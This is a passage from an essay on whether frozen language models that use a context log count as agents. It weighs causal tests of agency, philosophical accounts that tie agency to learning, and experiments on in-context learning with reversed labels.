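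The swap has to apply to both rounds. If the experimenters changed the payoffs only in round 2, the logs would be the same as before and the model would still pick left with probability 0.74. The model adapts to the current payoffs only because the earlier ones predict them. A bandit algorithm and the mouse have the same limitation.

### Two ways of drawing the graph

People on both sides of the dispute can accept every number in the table. They disagree about which numbers describe the decision rule.

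One way to draw the causal graph is to treat the context as an object-level variable with an arrow into the action, C → D. The decision rule is then π_θ(a | C) for every possible context, and swapping the payoffs does not change it. If experimenters hold the log at "left, won" and vary the payoffs, the model will pick left with probability 0.9 every time. There is no arrow from Ũ to D̃, so the algorithms find no decision and the model fails the test.

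On the other drawing, the experimenters marginalise the log, as in the bandit example. The decision rule is now the weighted average, P(a | q), which changes from 0.74 to 0.26. An arrow runs from Ũ to D̃, and the model passes if that arrow is terminal. (A theorem mentioned earlier, by Jørgensen and colleagues, says that under certain conditions parts with constant mechanisms never combine into a non-trivial agent. It doesn't exclude this case, because the log includes rewards, and the mechanism behind them varies.)

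*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ambiguity for any policy that maps inputs to actions. Such a policy is adaptive if every change in output counts as adapting, but fixed if the test is whether the same input always produces the same action. The paper argues that agency can be attributed only relative to a reference frame, which includes a boundary around the system and a decision about which changes in behaviour count. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), put the point formally by defining a learning rule as a function that selects a "base agent" for each history. A frozen model fits this definition if the history is C and the base agent it selects is the induced policy.

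The ambiguity also affects how researchers classify deployed systems. According to *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026), a system that uses its final trained policy for all future actions is not a continual learner. But the paper acknowledges that considering different policies or a different learning rule can reverse this classification.

Is there any reason to prefer one drawing? Ryan Carey, who had written about AI incentives with Tom Everitt, raised a version of this question in an online discussion of the work by Kenton and colleagues. He objected that applying the test to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy (whether a spinal reflex does, for instance), and doubted that there was an objectively right answer. Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the formalism relies on a division of the variables, but replied that the bandit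 appendix provides a natural division for any repeated game. The events of a single round are object-level variables, and whatever carries over from earlier rounds acts through the policy.

This seems the best available answer. It makes a log of previous rounds part of the policy and leaves the current observation s at the object level. Anyone who accepts the bandit as an agent on these grounds should therefore accept a frozen model with a log as one too.

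What counts as a round is still open. For a model that sends parcels, a round could be one parcel, and the log of earlier parcels carries over to the next round. A round could also be a whole conversation. If no memory connects one conversation to another, the model starts each one by choosing between the two couriers with the same probabilities, however many parcels were lost the day before. If rounds are conversations, then, a frozen chat model resembles the frozen policies that Kenton and colleagues had in mind.

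### Whether the modeller decides the answer

The test's labels depend on the choice of variables in the diagram, and one might object that this makes the test of little use. Kenton and colleagues accept the dependence and illustrate it with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a factory builds the thermometer from it (T), and the reading is correct or not (C), so the diagram is B → T → C.

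A modeller who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and correctness as variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if the temperature scale changed. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds that the thermometer is a decision, and one who leaves out correctness finds that the blueprint is a decision made to produce a certain thermometer.

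Kenton and colleagues say these results are consistent because T̃ stands for something different in each. When the blueprint is in the diagram, T̃ describes how the factory turns blueprints into thermometers. When it isn't, T̃ describes which thermometers get made, and that does depend on the temperature scale.

The same is true of D̃ in the slot-machine example. If the diagram includes the log, D̃ is the complete set of the model's responses to possible logs, which doesn't adapt, but if we marginalise the log, D̃ is how the model tends to choose on a machine with given payoffs, which does adapt. Experimenters can check either claim. Inspectors usually want to know what a system will tend to do if the world changes, which is a reason to be more interested in the second.

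But the choice of variables matters more for the frozen model than for the thermometer. All three thermometer diagrams contain some kind of agent, whereas the frozen model's diagram contains one agent or none, depending on whether it includes the log. Zachary Kenton wrote in the online discussion that they had no results on the matter, but expected that reducing the number of variables might change the number of agents but not whether there were any. The frozen model appears to be a counterexample, at least if marginalising a log counts as such a reduction.

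*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, which explains a 2017 result by Rubenstein, proposes a further standard that can narrow the choice. A high-level variable is a good one if its effect is the same however the low-level details bring it about. The induced policy meets this standard for one choice at a time. Many different logs could lead the model to pick left with probability 0.9, and they all have the same effect on its next choice, but their effects may differ after that. A model with a single win for the left arm in its log might abandon that arm after one loss, while a model with a hundred wins might take much longer. Over several rounds, then, the policy leaves out details of the log that affect later choices, so an experimenter would have to control the log's length and content as well.

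### Three cases

A commentator on an online forum questioned the verdict on frozen policies by describing three systems. The first is a policy in the mouse's three-square world that learned to go left every time because the cheese was always on the left during training. Moving the cheese doesn't change what the policy does, since it has no inputs that could indicate the move. It also has no log to marginalise, so it fails the test whichever way the diagram is drawn.

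The second policy can see the grid, and it has learned to go to the cheese wherever it is, even though the cheese was always on the left in training. Under Everitt's division of the variables, this policy is not an agent, although the commentator was inclined to call it one, because seeing the cheese is part of the current round and the rule "go towards the cheese" never changes.

Suppose somebody marginalises the sight of the cheese anyway. When the cheese goes from being on the right 90% of the time to 10%, the policy goes from choosing right on 90% of visits to 10%, which looks like adaptation. But if the probability of keeping its footing on the ice falls to 0.25, the policy still heads for the cheese and reaches it on only a quarter of its visits, although heading the other way would succeed on three quarters. It also fails the cut-off test because, like the mouse that turns towards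 the smell of cheese by reflex, it responds to where the cheese is but not to what its own movements do.

In the third case, a language model with fixed weights acts in an open-ended simulation. When somebody lowers the gravity, the model detects the change, reasons about it in its context and changes how it moves. The commentator thought the model was clearly an agent, and suggested treating in-context learning as the process that sets the policy, the role Kenton and colleagues gave to training. Treating it this way has the same effect as marginalising the log.

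Suppose the model throws balls at a target. Under weaker gravity its first throws go too far, the results enter the context, and later throws are softer. Its throwing policy, averaged over the possible results of the early throws, therefore depends on gravity. Whether it passes the test then depends on premise 4. If the model kept adjusting its aim after learning that the score no longer depended on where the ball landed, it would be responding to something other than the score.

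Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) created 22 simulated worlds rather like this one, with physics that deliberately differs from our own, including several with unfamiliar laws of gravity. They asked language-model agents to discover the worlds' laws of motion. Success would show that a model can change its conclusions in response to evidence about altered physics. The case described on the forum also requires the model to use those conclusions to pursue some other goal, and a model that is good at discovering the laws might still be poor at using them.

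### Whether the test becomes too easy

Marginalising inputs could make almost anything count as an agent. Suppose the thermostat normally has the heater on half the time. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the temperature drops and the thermostat leaves the heater on permanently. Averaged over temperatures, its probability of having the heater on has risen from 0.5 to 1 in response to a change in what that action does. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar, more general result, that one can understand every agent, in the broad sense of a rule from histories to actions, as searching over another set of agents. If this were all that adaptation required, the causal criterion would exclude very little.

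The cut-off test prevents this. If we disconnect the heater, so that switching it on does nothing, the thermostat still switches on more in a cold week than in a warm one. Its response doesn't depend on having any effect, so the arrow isn't terminal and the thermostat still fails.

The frozen transformer in the worked example does better. To cut off its choices from their effects, the experimenters make both arms pay with the same probability. If that probability is 0.8, the model picks left in round 2 with probability

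0.5 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.5.

If both arms give a reward with probability 0.2, the answer is again 0.5. The model's overall policy stops responding to the rewards when its choice doesn't affect them, as premise 4 requires.

However, the model fails if an attendant ignores its choice and pulls an arm at random, and the log records the attendant's pulls. The frequencies in the table still apply, so the model names the left arm with probability 0.74 before the payoffs are swapped and 0.26 afterwards, even though its answer affects nothing. If the log instead paired each payout with the arm the model named, a win would follow either name half the time, and the model would stay at 0.5. A rule this simple treats every entry in the log as a result of the model's own choice. A language model could do better, because its context can also state who pulled the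 arm, but only an experiment can show whether a given model uses that information.

Even a real agent might keep naming the better arm after its answer stops affecting which arm the attendant pulls, since it loses nothing by doing so. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an agent always breaks ties in the same way. Experimenters can't assume that, but they could offer a small payment for saying "right". A system that names arms for the sake of the winnings should say "right" to collect the payment when its answer has no other effect.

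*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a closely related test that applies to one outcome at a time. An agent acted with the intention of causing an outcome if some alternative action would have suited it equally well, had that alternative been certain to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still want to light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

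The test suits frozen models because it depends only on their behaviour, and Ward and colleagues apply it to language models. But they show that the behavioural version matches their definition of intention only if the agent is optimal across a wide range of changes and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. A language model that names an arm because the word "won" appears beside it violates the second condition, and premise 4 is meant to detect such responses.

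A four-row table is at most a very modest agent, but this is less troubling if adaptation comes in degrees. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. The transformer in the example adapts after a single round, but it can respond only to changes in the payoffs. It wins with probability 0.644, while always picking the better arm would win with probability 0.8. A bandit algorithm with a longer memory would adapt more effectively, and a person could also respond to an announcement that the machine is broken.

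### Responses fixed in training

Another objection to the argument is that training determined all four responses in the table. The model may therefore seem to be merely executing an instruction, "after a loss, switch", that training put there. On this view, any agency belongs to the training process, just as the thermostat's belongs to its designers.

Everitt applied this reasoning to the spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. The reflex therefore reflects what Everitt called an agentic decision by evolution. Everitt contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves, and suggested that humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

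But an earlier process can determine how a system learns without determining what it will learn. Evolution shaped how humans learn, yet we don't conclude that a person who stops using an unreliable courier is only executing evolution's instructions. By Everitt's own standard, the test for a frozen model is whether it can adapt to an unfamiliar environment without retraining. A single stored response to a familiar change doesn't show this. If the model can work out how an unfamiliar machine pays out and choose accordingly, the objection is much weaker.

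Training can apparently produce the more general ability. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) studied systems that, like a language model training on text, learned without acting. The paper reports that they could learn strategies for discovering causal structure and use them in new situations once they could act, particularly when the training included explanations. The causal structures were small, so the result is better evidence that such learning is possible than of how far it extends.

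*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a system which chooses well across many environments cannot just store the best action for each one, and must contain something that predicts the results of actions. If this is right, a frozen model that chooses well across many environments cannot be just a lookup table with an entry for every possible log. The paper cites Richens and Everitt, who proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes must have learned a causal model of the world.

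No network has room for a separate entry for every possible log of the two-armed machine. Each round has four possible log entries, so 50 rounds allow 4⁵⁰ different logs, or about 10³⁰. But a short program can handle all of them by counting each arm's wins and losses, and those counts are a very small model of the machine. Choosing well between two arms is therefore weak evidence of a richer model. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to systems that adapt to a wide range of changes, and swapping two payoffs is only one change.

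### The model alone and the model with its context

In the worked example, only the model together with its log could pass the test. Without the log, the model goes back to picking each arm with probability 0.5, whatever the payoffs have been. The weights alone fail because they keep no record of what happened. Saying that "the model" adapts is accurate only if "the model" includes the context it is using at the time.

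Abel and colleagues discuss a similar question about boundaries, using the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, one might draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. We have less choice about where to draw it for a frozen model, because a person without the stick can still adapt to a great deal, while a frozen model that receives no information about its results can't adapt to any change in them.

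Deployed products may contain other parts that adapt. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) treats the language model as a frozen policy π_θ(a | s, C) and uses rewards to train only a separate outer policy, which selects C from 729 configurations of settings such as prompt style and memory type. *OLIVIA* (2026) also leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small decision layer that learns from feedback which of the available actions to take.

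Either product might adapt to a change in payoffs even if its language model doesn't use rewards. Experimenters can find the source of the adaptation by freezing the outer policy or the decision layer and swapping the payoffs again. If the product stops adapting, the added component was necessary. If it still adapts, and stops only when they remove the log, the frozen model was using the log to adapt.

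## Philosophical accounts that tie agency to learning

Kenton and colleagues' causal criterion for agency concerns what a system would do if its actions had different effects. Several philosophers instead hold that a system is an agent partly because of how it came to behave as it does, and especially because it learned from what followed its earlier outputs. Some of their accounts are more favourable to a frozen model than the causal criterion is, since the model has learned, at least during training. But the philosophers disagree about which learning counts.

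### Dretske's learning condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that this requires learning. Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states Dretske's view as three conditions. An output of type B is an action if an internal state of type R causes it, and:

1. States of type R correlate with some feature of the environment, E.
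2. The system learns to produce B when it is in such a state.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with E.

For Dretske, a system acts only if it learned the link between its internal state and its behaviour. Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. The reward links pecking to a state of the bird's visual system that correlates with red pellets, and the bird then pecks because it "thinks" that red pellets are in front of it. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold and switches on the heater, but its maker built in the link. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, got its link from evolution. On Dretske's view, neither the thermostat nor the plant acts, because neither learned anything. Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter more than evolution or design.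 Butlin replies briefly that agents should have some independence from what their designers knew, but mostly grants Dretske the point.

Freezing a system makes no difference on this view, because the conditions concern how its internal states came to be linked to its output. A language model that learned to continue French text in French has internal states that correlate with French input, and training linked them to French output. It would therefore seem to act whenever it writes French, with or without a long context. Dretske, however, thought that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning.

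Butlin thinks the three conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, the training algorithm compared the network's answer with the correct label and adjusted the weights. Some pattern of activity came to correlate with pandas, and training preserved the weights that connected this pattern to the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't pursue any goal. It has the function of classifying images, but a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

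### Butlin's argument from instrumental value

AlexNet was trained with supervised learning, in which the training data contain the correct output for every input. Its label for one picture does not affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learning system gets only a score, and its outputs help determine its later inputs. To do well, it has to learn to reach situations where rewards are available.

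Butlin's main example is DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the temporal difference error,

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the best action there.

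Suppose a game begins with two doors. The right door gives one point and ends the game. The left door gives nothing but leads to a chest worth ten points. All the estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each adjustment corrects half the error. When the system first opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it takes the left door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for that door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the right door can never exceed 1, so the system now prefers the left door. It does so because the door leads to the chest, although going through the door has never itself earned a point.

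Butlin holds that an entity is an agent exactly when learning has helped to determine how at least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and the process behind those outputs is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and its function is to promote some form of feedback over a whole episode. Many algorithms qualify, including R-Max, which learns a model of its environment and looks ahead through it, and Monte Carlo control, which only averages the total reward that followed each choice. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) adds that systems which search forward through a model can act for reasons, a more demanding form of agency.

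Butlin prefers to say that an output is an action if it has the right kind of cause. After engineers stop training DQN and fix its weights, it still makes its moves because of a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value. On this account, learning during training is enough for agency, and the system doesn't have to keep changing. Butlin also sees some attraction in defining agents as entities with the capacity to learn, in which case DQN would stop being an agent once its weights were fixed.

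A drawback of this view is that two systems with identical behaviour can differ in whether they count as agents. Engineers could record the moves of a trained DQN and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy them. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its own learning process only matched outputs to inputs. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Anyone who adopts this account can't determine whether a system is an agent from its behaviour alone, and would need to know how the developers trained it.

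The 2022 paper concludes that language models with only pre-training are not agents. During pre-training, a model's predictions don't affect the text it receives next, so it can't learn to exploit such an effect. In use, each word the model produces becomes part of its input, and planning ahead would help, but its training didn't teach it to choose words for their effect on later input. A longer context wouldn't change this conclusion.

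Few people now use such a model directly. Butlin mentions that developers sometimes fine-tune models by reinforcement learning but does not say whether this makes the models agents. The definition suggests that it can. When a model is scored on a whole reply, each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and training favours words that lead to high-scoring replies. Most chat assistants have had this kind of training.

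### Chatbots with and without a memory

Butlin returned to the question in "The agency in language agents". In the abstract on PhilPeople, he says it isn't obvious that language agents are agents at all, since they select outputs by querying language models. The teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise the paper's criterion and conclusions. According to this summary, an agent is an entity *capable* of producing outputs that its sensitivity to instrumental value may explain. A system has this sensitivity if it uses information about goals to change itself in ways that make it more likely to take actions that serve those goals over several steps.

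According to the slides, Butlin considers a basic chatbot with no fine-tuning a borderline case, whose status depends on whether its in-context learning is systematic enough. Butlin counts a chatbot fine-tuned on human ratings as an agent, but with a reservation, because its training rewards replies to single prompts, not whole conversations. Such a model has learned to choose words that improve the finished reply, but it may not have learned to ask a question now so that it can give a better answer three messages later. Butlin is more confident about "generative agents", simulated characters with memories and lists of goals, and most confident about Reflexion, a design in which a language model evaluates its own attempts and uses the results.

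If the slides are accurate, Butlin now thinks that in-context learning may be enough to make a system an agent, whereas the 2022 paper held that only training could. The weights needn't change, because a generative agent modifies itself by adding to a store of text. A pre-trained model with an empty context has nothing to learn from, but one with a long record of its attempts and their results might qualify as an agent for as long as it has the record.

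De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that such a temporary change is learning in the mathematical sense, even though the model doesn't explicitly encode what it observes and relies on its prior knowledge and any examples in the prompt. Butlin's condition is narrower. A model that picks up the format of a translation task from five examples has learned something in de Wynter's sense but doesn't meet Butlin's condition, because it hasn't learned which of its own outputs lead to better results later.

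### An individual history

For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, it matters less how a system learned than whether the learning belongs to it as an individual. They want a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. Three factors have to influence an agent's actions and goals, and its actions and goals must influence them in turn:

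- its accessible history, which is what this particular system has learned and achieved
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the set of ways in which it can interact with its environment, and which it can extend
- its external environment.

An agent also forms goals beyond those it started with. A capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may then try to crack open any object it finds.

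Training can't provide all this, because it produces a type of system, and every copy starts out the same. A frozen model that answers a single prompt therefore fails. So does Coscientist, a 2023 system that connected GPT-4 to web search, a documentation reader, a code runner, and laboratory equipment. It could carry out chemical reactions on request, but it was limited to those four tools, and its context reset after each experiment.

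Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more positive about the generative agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023, and think there is a case for calling them genuine agents within their simulation. ChatGPT decided the actions of 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character began with a paragraph describing its identity. The software added the character's actions and their effects to a memory stream, retrieved relevant entries before the next action, and occasionally had the model draw general conclusions from them. When the character Sam Moore met Latoya Williams, for instance, a record of their conversation entered Sam's memory and influenced their next meeting. Park and colleagues had claimed only that the characters' behaviour was believable. The characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up events, and it's unclear how well the design would work in the open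 world.

On this account, learning must leave a lasting change, but a text file can store that change while the weights stay frozen. A long context provides a history only until someone clears the context, and the system also needs a way to extend its repertoire. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil predicted that systems meeting their conditions might already exist by the time their paper appeared. A coding agent that saves notes and writes new tools for later sessions would be a good candidate today if it also forms new goals.

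That last condition is hard to apply, even to Smallville. Several characters changed their plans after Isabella Rodriguez invited them to a Valentine's Day party, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count the new plans as new goals. According to the slides, Butlin thinks the designers had fixed the characters' goals, since the characters reflected on their memories and not on their goals. Butlin takes this as a reason to deny that they have desires, although they are still agents.

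A system's history can also influence its behaviour without the system learning from consequences. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe how a character that has often done musical things might conclude "I like music" and act accordingly. This conclusion depends on what the character did, not on the results, so the character might keep playing as before even if audiences began to walk out instead of applauding. Such an influence helps a system meet their definition but not the causal criterion.

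### Agents that maintain themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents, with or without added memory. They draw on embodied theories of mind, which hold that having a mind depends on having and using a body. They set three conditions for agency. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself (individuality). Some things must be good or bad for it because of what it needs to keep going (normativity). It must also be the source of its interaction with its environment rather than merely react to it (interactional asymmetry).

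A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions for agency. Its metabolism makes its own parts, sugar is good for it because it keeps the metabolism running, and the bacterium controls its own movement. It doesn't need to learn to do any of this. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would disagree, because they think a single-celled organism reacts according to its kind and not its individual experience. Barandiaran and Almendros think learning matters in more complex agents, whose actions form habits that in turn make up who they are.

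A language model isn't the product of its own activity, and Barandiaran and Almendros add that its activity doesn't even affect it directly. Processing a text after training doesn't change the model, and its outputs affect it only when they come back as inputs. They compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They concede that feeding outputs back can make a model more of a source of its own behaviour, particularly when it has tools and an external memory. A long context thus brings the model closer to interactional asymmetry, but the model still doesn't sustain itself, and its standards of success come from its developers and users.

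On Barandiaran and Almendros's account, a language model that kept training during use would still not be an agent, because it would still be learning to meet somebody else's standard. As evidence, they say that language models don't realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them to look for it. This argument is now much weaker, since current reasoning models often correct a step unprompted. They could reply that the standard for a correct step still came from training.

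The comparison with Leonard also supports their opponents' case. Barandiaran and Almendros say that he uses his notes to regain the agency he lost through amnesia. If so, an external record can replace an internal memory, and Leonard differs from the model in having a life of his own to maintain. They accept that language models could easily count as agents on theories that equate thinking with information processing. The causal criterion doesn't require self-maintenance either, so a frozen model with a log could meet it, but Barandiaran and Almendros would still say that the model wasn't an agent.

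### Two cases that divide Butlin from the causal criterion

If engineers trained DQN on a game, froze it, and then swapped left and right on the joystick, the network would respond to each screen as before and lose. Kenton and colleagues would say that the frozen policy isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt. In Butlin's view, it is still an agent. It pushes left because doing so used to lead to points, although its actions now fail.

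The verdicts are reversed for a bandit algorithm. Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent, but Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems generally aren't agents, because pulling an arm doesn't change the state of the environment. The system therefore doesn't need to learn how to reach better situations.

But pulling an arm can change what the system knows. Suppose one arm is known to pay with probability 0.6, while a new arm pays either every time or never, with equal chances. In a single round the known arm is the better choice, by 0.6 to 0.5. Over two rounds, choosing the known arm twice gives an expected 1.2 payouts. A system that tries the new arm first can stay with it if it pays and otherwise go back to the known arm, which gives

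0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3.

Accepting a lower chance of winning now to choose better later looks like instrumental behaviour in Butlin's sense if the record of the first pull counts as part of the next input, as it does for a frozen language model with a log.

The transformer in the earlier example doesn't explore in this way, since its first choice is random no matter how many rounds remain. A model with more foresight would try the new arm if it expected a second round, and choose the known arm if it expected only one. It would also choose the known arm if it learned that someone would delete the log between rounds, because trying the new arm would then yield only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. This pattern would be good evidence that the model chooses some outputs for what they make possible later. Butlin's 2022 account would also require that the model acquired this habit from a learning process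 sensitive to such benefits, which can't be established from the model's choices alone.

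## Learning from examples in the prompt

A frozen model can change its answers even when its prompt contains no record of its past choices. If the worked examples in the prompt follow an unusual rule, the model may follow it too. This changes its induced policy, but it is less clear that the model has adapted to the effects of its actions, which the causal criterion requires.

### A rule and its reverse

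Suppose a hotel chain uses a model to label guests' reviews. Prompt A contains four examples:

- "The staff were wonderful": positive
- "The heating was broken": negative
- "We slept very well": positive
- "The bathroom was dirty": negative

The new review, s, is "Breakfast was superb". Prompt B contains the same reviews with every label reversed, so that wonderful staff are "negative" and a dirty bathroom is "positive". A model might give π_θ(positive | s, A) = 0.95 and π_θ(positive | s, B) = 0.15 (invented figures). The difference,

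Δ = π_θ(positive | s, A) − π_θ(positive | s, B) = 0.80,

measures how much the labels in the prompt affect the answer. A model that relied only on what "positive" usually means would have a Δ of zero.

Random labels are a different test from reversed labels because they contain no rule to learn. A model that calls the breakfast review positive after seeing random labels may have ignored them, or it may have found no pattern and used the usual meaning. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) draws the same distinction, treating the normal answer as correct when the labels are random and the new one as correct when they are reversed.

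### The first experiments

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of text in the examples and the format all mattered more. This suggested that examples mainly help a model identify a task it can already do.

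A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by a team mostly from Google, reversed the labels instead. It gave models 16 examples of each class and scored their answers against the normal labels. With two possible labels, guessing scores 50% and following the reversed rule perfectly scores 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it mostly followed the reversed rule. If it had applied that rule as accurately as the normal one, it would have scored 9.7%, which suggests that the normal rule still had some influence.

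Smaller models did not score below chance, and the Google team concluded that the ability to override habits emerges with scale. Training also made a difference. Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% with reversed labels, but versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never scored below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, even when given as many examples as would fit in their contexts.

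### Newer results

Small models still often fail to follow reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. After eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the reversed label to 51.6% of the film reviews in one collection and 52.6% in another. Random guessing would give 50%, so the examples weakened the old rule without establishing the new one.

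Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn reversed labels from a few examples, citing an "override rate" of zero. But this rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible. The coin-toss figures are better evidence, though they may partly reflect the small number of examples. One reversed example lowered the model's accuracy on film reviews by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model did learn reversed labels for financial text, but needed substantially more examples to do so than to adopt a persona.

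The best recent evidence comes from *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone, 2026), which tested how well models predict whether peptides (short chains of amino acids) will assemble themselves into larger structures. The prompt contained 294 labelled peptides, and the test used 74 others. The scores are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each class. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.857 with correct labels, 0.696 with no examples and 0.164 with every label reversed.

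Random guessing would score about 0.48 on this test. A model that was only confused by the reversed labels should have scored near that, so GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 0.164 is strong evidence that it was applying the reversed rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the models generally used the labels. They instructed the models to prefer patterns that the examples supported, and GPT-6.1 Sol might follow a reversed rule less readily without that instruction.

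GPT-6.1 Sol also seems able to learn a rule it didn't already know. In another task, it had to predict which peptide compounds strongly reduce surface tension, using data published after its training ended. Its score rose from 0.291 without examples to 0.762 with them.

### Following a pattern in the labels

A very simple program can behave in much the same way. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the examples most similar to a new input and gives it the label that most of them have. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave the same examples to this classifier and three language models. When the examples were closely relevant to the new input, the models and the classifier mostly gave the same answers. With ten examples, the classifier sorted news stories by topic with 88% accuracy, and the models scored 88% or 89%.

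On film reviews, the models scored 90% or more, while the classifier scored only 72%. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that models fall back on what they learned in training when the examples help little. The similarity between a model's answers and those of a nearest-neighbour classifier shows that a system can produce such answers without representing their effects. It doesn't prove that the two work the same way internally, and theories of the model's internal process include gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

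A model can also follow labels that are plainly unsuitable. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight examples with the label "cat" and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were split evenly between "cat" and "dog". When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

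This is compatible with the 2022 finding about random labels, since random labels usually include all the real options, while Liu's examples left out the right one. In one model, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers, but the later layers replaced it with the label from the examples. Most of the models were not instruction-tuned. In one that was, the normal chat format reduced the accuracy gap to 18 points.

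### When the task switches partway through

Within each of prompts A and B, all the examples follow one rule. A long context may contain examples from before and after a rule change, and the older ones can interfere with the newer ones.

To study this, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks in *When Context Sticks*. Each example paired two input numbers with an output, which was a weighted sum of the inputs in the linear task and of their squares in the quadratic task. The researchers showed a model up to 20 linear examples, switched to quadratic ones without warning, and asked for a quadratic prediction.

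Three or more quadratic examples brought the error almost to zero when no linear examples came before them. Putting linear examples first generally increased the error. Further quadratic examples reduced it again, but each one helped less than the last. Models trained on all the linear tasks and then all the quadratic ones recovered fastest from the switch to quadratic examples, while models trained on the two in random order recovered least. The first group did much worse when the examples switched from quadratic to linear, apparently because they had partly forgotten the linear task.

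Rød and colleagues caution that their results don't directly measure how large commercial models behave. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna-13B, a chat model, answered questions about a short story perfectly when the story was alone in the context. Its accuracy fell to about 75% when the context held eight stories. Summarising the earlier stories didn't help, but removing the oldest ones kept accuracy stable.

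Recovery can also be very fast. When Liu replaced the last of the eight "cat" examples with a correctly labelled dog, accuracy went from 0% to 100%. The same example had no effect when it came first. So how quickly a model picks up a new rule depends on the order of the examples as well as on how much evidence they provide.

### Applying the cut-off test

To apply the causal criterion to the hotel's model, we have to give its answers an effect. Suppose that "positive" sends a review to the website team and "negative" sends it to the complaints desk. The hotel chain then swaps the two labels, so that "negative" sends a review to the website team. Clerks update the examples in the prompt to match the current labels, so the model reverses its answers and reviews still reach the right people.

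So far, this looks like adaptation. If we average over the examples that clerks might write, an arrow runs from the mechanism that sets the code to the model's decision rule. That arrow is terminal only if it passes the cut-off test: the model must stop responding to the code once its answers affect nothing. Suppose that clerks start sorting every review by hand and throw away the model's answers, but keep writing examples, and the chain swaps the codes again.

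A model that follows the labels will still reverse its answers, and its Δ will still be 0.80, even though its answers no longer send reviews anywhere. The arrow fails the test, so there is no terminal edge and the model's answer is not a decision. The model is following a pattern in its context that happened to be useful while its answers had an effect.

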